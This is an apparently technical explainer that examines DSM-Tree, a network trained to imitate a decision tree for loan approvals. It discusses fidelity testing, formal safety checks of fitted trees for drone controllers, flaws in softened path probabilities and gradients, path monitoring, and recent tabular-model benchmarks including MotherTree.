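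### Fitting a new tree to the student

If the student is hard to analyze, someone could train a new tree on its outputs and analyze that tree instead, much as Frosst and Hinton trained a tree to imitate their image classifier. Farooq and Iqbal went further and used their fitted trees to check safety. Their networks controlled five drones that exchanged messages while looking for three targets on a 20 by 20 grid. For each drone, they trained a tree on 100,000 examples of the network's choices among five actions.

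In a fidelity test on 20,000 new examples, the trees and their networks chose the same action 97.9% of the time. A tree of depth 10 would be easier to read but agreed only 91.2% of the time, and increasing the depth to 20 raised agreement to just 98.3%.

The variables mattered even more than the depth. Trees of depth 15 reached 78.2% using the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes. The higher figure required 50 designed variables, such as the distance to the nearest target. A tree can therefore predict most of a network's choices by testing quantities that the network never received as inputs, so those tests don't show how the network made them.

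Farooq and Iqbal then converted the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random steps. Of the 18 requirements they checked, 16 held, including all five on safety. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. They also ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated missions and give both sets of figures for six requirements:

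| Event | Calculated from the trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a safe distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures are close partly because only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks happened when another drone was within two squares. Most of the disagreements (68%) happened where a drone had at least three others within communication range.

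This agreement is an observation about simulated missions and doesn't follow from the proof. Farooq and Iqbal do give a worst-case bound for the networks:

probability of a collision with the networks ≤ probability with the trees + number of steps × share of choices that differ

With 200 steps and 2.1% of choices differing, the bound on collision risk is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, as the paper acknowledges. Guaranteeing a collision risk below 1% would require the tree and network to differ on at most about one choice in 28,600. A test on 20,000 examples couldn't confirm so low a rate, even if it found no differences. With five drones choosing at every step, the requirement would be stricter still.

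Even the figures for the trees are approximate. The PRISM model sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one, to allow for cases that the tree gets wrong. It also assumes random starting positions and estimates the behaviour of neighbouring drones from 1,000 simulated missions. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge these limitations and don't claim that their results are guaranteed upper bounds on the risk.

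The best evidence that the networks are safe therefore comes from the simulations, which didn't need the trees. The trees are still useful for inspection. Farooq and Iqbal suggest tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely, so that auditors have 8 to 15 nodes to read instead of 1,800.

The worst-case bound is more useful for a bank, because each applicant gets only one decision. Suppose a fitted tree never refuses applicants from a certain group, and the student disagrees with it on 2% of all applicants. Refused members of that group then make up at most 2% of all applicants. But if the group is only 4% of applicants, the student could be refusing half of it, so protecting a small group requires measuring fidelity within that group.

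A bank that uses DSM-Tree and needs proofs could more simply let the teacher make the decisions, because the teacher is already a readable tree that a program can check. Fitting a tree to the student makes more sense when the student has improved on the teacher and the bank wants to know how.

Such a tree could also show which variables the student uses, if the examples separate them. In the same records, a split at income 40 and a split at debt 15 predict the student's turn at level 0 equally well, so a new tree might put either at its root. Someone could shuffle the debts among the applicants, run the new cases through the student and grow a tree on its turns at level 0. That tree will split on debt if the student relies on debt.

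## What the student offers that the tree, or an ordinary network, does not

Under Algorithm 4, DSM-Tree's student can't classify an applicant without the teacher tree, so any bank that runs the student could use the tree instead. The tree needs at most 15 comparisons for each applicant. The student needs up to 15 runs of about 75,000 multiplications each, which can total more than a million, and it sometimes takes the wrong branch.

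### Reasons for using the student instead of the tree

Ramachandran and Sra suggest several advantages, but their experiments test only accuracy:

| Possible advantage | What they claim | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother boundaries | The student can generalise beyond the tree's exact boundaries | Nothing |
| Gradients | The student is fully differentiable | Nothing |
| Joint training with other networks | The method enables "end-to-end learning" | Nothing |
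| Better accuracy | The student beats its teacher on Heart Disease | Five datasets, with a gain on one |

The student's probabilities change smoothly, but its answers still change abruptly at a boundary, which can differ from the tree's in position and shape. For example, it might lie at an income of 39 for some debts and 41 for others. This could be an improvement on the tree's straight cut at 40, but it would also make the student a worse copy. Ramachandran and Sra want the student both to match the tree on every input and to generalise beyond the tree's boundaries, but doing more of one means doing less of the other.

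Smoothness also partly conflicts with their reason for using a tree. They write that networks usually lack the tree's preference for splits on a single variable and struggle with "jumpy" tabular data. A student with smoother boundaries would lose some of what the tree was supposed to teach it.

Accuracy is also a weak reason to use the student. The student was less accurate than the tree on four of the five datasets, and its gain on the fifth probably comes from three patients. Anyone who has trained DSM-Tree also has the random forest that labelled the teacher's training data. A forest is usually more accurate than a single tree, so a bank that cared most about accuracy could use the forest. The published results leave out the forest's accuracy, so they don't show how much less accurate the tree and the student are.

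Gradients are a better reason, because an ordinary tree can't provide them. Suppose the bank has another network that estimates income from scanned payslips, and wants to train it to improve the final loan decisions. Gradient descent depends on how a small change in the estimated income affects the decision. Under Algorithm 4, such a change usually has no effect. If the probability of a left turn rises from 0.55 to 0.56, the applicant still goes left and reaches the same leaf, so the slope is zero and the payslip network learns nothing.

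The student's training avoids this problem because its loss uses the probability of each turn instead of a single chosen turn. Joint training would have to keep these probabilities all the way to the answer, but Ramachandran and Sra do not describe such a version. A network translated directly from the tree would also provide gradients, without any imitation, if smooth curves replaced its step functions.

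### Softening the turns

The obvious solution is to send each applicant both ways at every level, in proportion to the student's probabilities. The probability of a leaf is then the product of the probabilities of the turns on its path, and the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of the leaves that give it. This takes little compute, since the student still runs only once per level.

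Suppose the student gives the applicant with income 38, savings 8 and debt 10 a probability of 0.55 for left at level 0 and 0.9 for right at level 1:

| Leaf | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 | refuse |
| left, right | 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495 | grant |
| right, left | 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 | grant |
| right, right | 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 | refuse |

The tree would grant this loan at any income, because nodes A and B both lead to "grant" for this applicant. The decision only looks close because "grant" gets 0.54 and "refuse" gets 0.46.

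The doubt arises because the student's turns depend on the level, not the node. Turning right at level 1 is correct at node A, but the calculation applies the same probability of 0.9 at node B, where turning right means a debt of 20 or more. A soft tree with separate probabilities for each node, such as 0.9 for right at A and 0.9 for left at B, would give "grant" a probability of 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.9.

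Better predictions of the individual turns wouldn't solve this. Suppose the student is 55% sure that the income is below 40 and certain about the savings and debt. The teacher turns right at level 1 only if the applicant is at node A, so the correct probability for that turn is also 0.55. The softened answer is then

0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505

Both turn probabilities are now exactly right, but the result is even closer to a coin toss. The applicant goes either left then right, or right then left, and both paths lead to "grant". Multiplying the probabilities treats the turns as independent, so almost half of the total goes to two paths that the tree would never use for someone with these savings and this debt.

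In a deeper tree, one uncertain test can be counted many times. Suppose the student gives the correct turn at the root a probability of 0.55, with no uncertainty about the other tests, but the two branches call for opposite turns at seven lower levels. The correct turn at each of those levels then also gets 0.55, so the correct path gets 0.55^8, or about 0.008, although 0.55 would be justified.

So a softened answer of 0.54 doesn't mean that the student is 54% confident in the loan. The probabilities are more useful when read one level at a time. Here, 0.55 means that the student puts only slightly more weight on left than on right at the root. To see whether this matters, one can follow the teacher tree down both branches and compare the answers.

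None of these numbers is the probability that the applicant will repay, either. The tree's turns involve no chance, and the student never trains on repayment records, so 0.55 can only express uncertainty about what the tree does. That reading holds only if the student is right about 55% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.55, which Ramachandran and Sra don't check.

The softened version can also give misleading gradients. If p is the probability of left at level 0 and q the probability of right at level 1, then

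probability of "grant" = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

The slope with respect to p is 2q − 1, which is 0.8 for this applicant. If the bank trained its payslip network on this case with "grant" as the target, gradient descent would raise p by lowering the estimated income, even if the estimate of 38 was correct. In the tree, income does not affect this applicant's answer.

A better solution would be to retrain the student with its earlier turns, or the current node, as an additional input. Each probability would then apply to a particular branch, so multiplying the probabilities along a path would be valid.

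### Checking the student against its teacher

The student has a clearer advantage over an ordinary network. A network trained only on loan outcomes returns a single probability of "grant", with no intermediate steps to check. The student returns the turn it takes at every level of the tree, and each turn can be checked against the teacher's.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
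| A turn probability close to 0.5 | Turns about which the student is unsure | Confident mistakes |
| The first level where student and teacher part | The node where the student leaves the tree's path | The reason it leaves |
| An alarm whenever their paths differ | Any departure from the tree's path by an applicant the bank checks | Mistakes they share, and correct turns for the wrong reason |

Comparing the student's paths with the tree's can reveal an error earlier than comparing their answers, which a bank could also do with an ordinary network. An example is the student that tests whether debt is below 15 instead of whether income is below 40. The tree sends an applicant with income 38, savings 8 and debt 16 left and then right, to "grant". The student sends the same applicant right, because the debt is above 15, and then left, because it is below 20, and also reaches "grant". The answers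 match, but the difference in paths exposes the error before the bank wrongly refuses anyone a loan. Comparing paths would not reveal the error, however, as long as the applicants with low incomes were also the ones with low debts.

The level at which the student's path leaves the tree's can help locate a fault. If most departures happen at the root for incomes between 37 and 40, the student has probably learned the threshold as 37. Departures at lower levels are harder to interpret because the student has to redo the income test at each level. Suppose it uses the correct threshold at the root but 37 at level 1. An applicant with income 39, savings 8 and debt 10 correctly goes left at the root. At level 1, the student then applies the debt test instead of the savings test and turns left again, to "refuse". The paths part at node A, which tests savings, because the student used the wrong income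 threshold.

It is less clear what the bank should do when the student's path differs from the tree's. If it always uses the tree's answer, the student adds nothing to the decisions, because the two models give the same answer whenever their paths match. If it uses the student's answer, the student's path contains at least one false statement about the applicant.

It could instead send these cases to a loan officer, but there are simpler ways to find doubtful cases, such as checking whether an income is close to a threshold, as 39.9 is to 40. The random forest would also give a better second opinion than the student, because the forest learned from the true labels, while the student learned to repeat the tree's mistakes.

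Monitoring makes more sense if the student has become part of a larger network, because joint training would change its weights. Comparing its turns with the tree's would show how far they had moved and at which levels. The overall rate at which the student leaves the tree's path is also useful. If that rate is normally 5% of applicants and rises to 15% one month, the new applicants probably differ from those in the student's training data.

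### How trees and networks compare on tables

Ramachandran and Sra present DSM-Tree as a way to give networks the strengths of trees. Their reason is that tree ensembles often outperform networks on tabular data, which was the usual finding a few years ago but is now out of date.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets that represent real prediction tasks, selected from 1,053. With ordinary tuning, the boosted-tree program CatBoost came first. When several tuned versions of each model were combined, the best neural networks equalled or beat the boosted trees. The paper calls trees versus deep learning a "false dichotomy", because an ensemble of both did better than any single kind of model.

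Since then, foundation models have overtaken both. These are large networks that train in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. Given a new table, they read its labelled rows as context and predict the missing labels without further training. The leaderboards use Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of comparisons. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the standings at the end of October 2026. These are the ratings for classification, with the four kinds of tuned network and boosted tree, the EBM and the forest all in their tuned and combined versions:

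| Model | Kind | TabArena, 38 datasets | BeyondArena, 98 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,920 | 1,405 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1,845 | 1,377 |
| RealMLP | neural network | 1,464 | 1,206 |
| TabM | neural network | 1,441 | 1,171 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,416 | 1,143 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,400 | 1,169 |
| EBM | readable additive model | 1,302 | not included |
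| Random forest | tree ensemble | 1,185 | 962 |

The two columns use different scales, so only differences within a column are meaningful. RealMLP's small lead over LightGBM on TabArena corresponds to winning 57% of comparisons, while Kumo-Tabular's lead over RealMLP corresponds to winning 93%. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that even the smallest of its three models is more than 300 points ahead of the best tuned networks and trees.

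BeyondArena includes harder conditions, such as very large tables and predictions for groups absent from the training data, like patients at a new hospital. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced the benchmark in June, found that foundation models were competitive on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but that tuned trees and networks did better on larger tables and new groups. The gap has since narrowed. In September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that tuned networks still led on large tables, new groups and predictions about later periods, but that its new foundation model matched the best of them on new groups and later periods when tables had no more than 100,000 rows.

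Networks therefore no longer need to imitate trees to do well on tables. An ordinary network still needs care, however. On TabArena's classification tasks, a plain network scored 1,087 and XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, scored 1,225, both with default settings. DSM-Tree doesn't close this kind of gap, because boosted trees get their strength from combining many trees, and the student copies only one. Neither leaderboard includes DSM-Tree or a single decision tree, but a single tree would probably rank below the random forest.

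A bank that wants a readable model could also consider the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate contribution for each variable and for some pairs of variables. The bank can plot each contribution as a curve or a map. The EBM's lead over the random forest corresponds to winning about 66% of comparisons, so a readable model can perform at least as well as a forest.

### Training a better tree

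If the bank specifically wants a tree, it could use a neural network to grow one. In *MotherTree*, Wang and Johansson (2026) train a transformer that takes a labelled table and outputs a complete decision tree of depth 5 in a single pass. Each test in the tree is an ordinary one on a single variable, and the finished tree works without the transformer.

The transformer first turns each row of the table into a list of numbers and averages the lists within each class. It uses these averages to produce a representation of every node in the tree, and each representation can also draw on those of the nodes above. For each node, it then scores all the variables, picks the one with the highest score and sets a threshold. The leaves get their probabilities from the training cases that reach them.

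Picking a variable and choosing a turn are both discrete choices, so they block gradients, as in DSM-Tree. Wang and Johansson use a "straight-through" method, which makes the discrete choice when calculating the answer but uses a substitute gradient in training. This wouldn't be enough for DSM-Tree's student, because changing its turn at level 0 still wouldn't change its turn at level 1, so the gradients would be misleading in the same way.

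The transformer learned from synthetic tables, which let it pick up general habits of tree-building that a method starting from scratch on 100 cases can't learn. Wang and Johansson tested it on 64 real classification datasets with between 100 and 1,000 training cases. They also tried fine-tuning each tree on its own dataset, a version they call MotherTree-Tune. The table shows the average AUC with up to 200 training cases:

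| Method | TabArena, two classes | TabArena, more classes | OpenML, two classes | OpenML, more classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.670 | 0.779 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
| CART trained on TabPFN's predictions | 0.659 | 0.780 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| GradTree (gradient descent from scratch) | 0.635 | 0.723 | 0.725 | 0.746 |
| MotherTree | 0.692 | 0.698 | 0.766 | 0.764 |
| MotherTree-Tune | 0.680 | 0.757 | 0.772 | 0.804 |

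Pretraining clearly helps gradient descent, since MotherTree-Tune beats GradTree in every column. Its advantage over CART is much smaller, and CART does better on TabArena tasks with more than two classes. MotherTree-Tune has the best average rank with 100 training cases.

Wang and Johansson also built artificial problems to defeat greedy methods. The correct label depended on whether an odd number of yes-or-no facts were true, so no single fact helped predict it. Several distracting variables each predicted the label fairly well, so a greedy method wastes its splits on them. MotherTree-Tune also got worse as the number of distracting variables grew, but more slowly than most other methods.

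MotherTree always produces a full tree of the same depth, even when a problem needs more or fewer tests. Still, a tree of depth 5 has at most 31 tests, so a loan officer could read all of it.

CART trained on TabPFN's predictions had the best average rank with 1,000 training cases, about the size of German Credit. This method is much like the first two stages of DSM-Tree, with a foundation model in place of the random forest, and it produces a tree that the bank can use directly.
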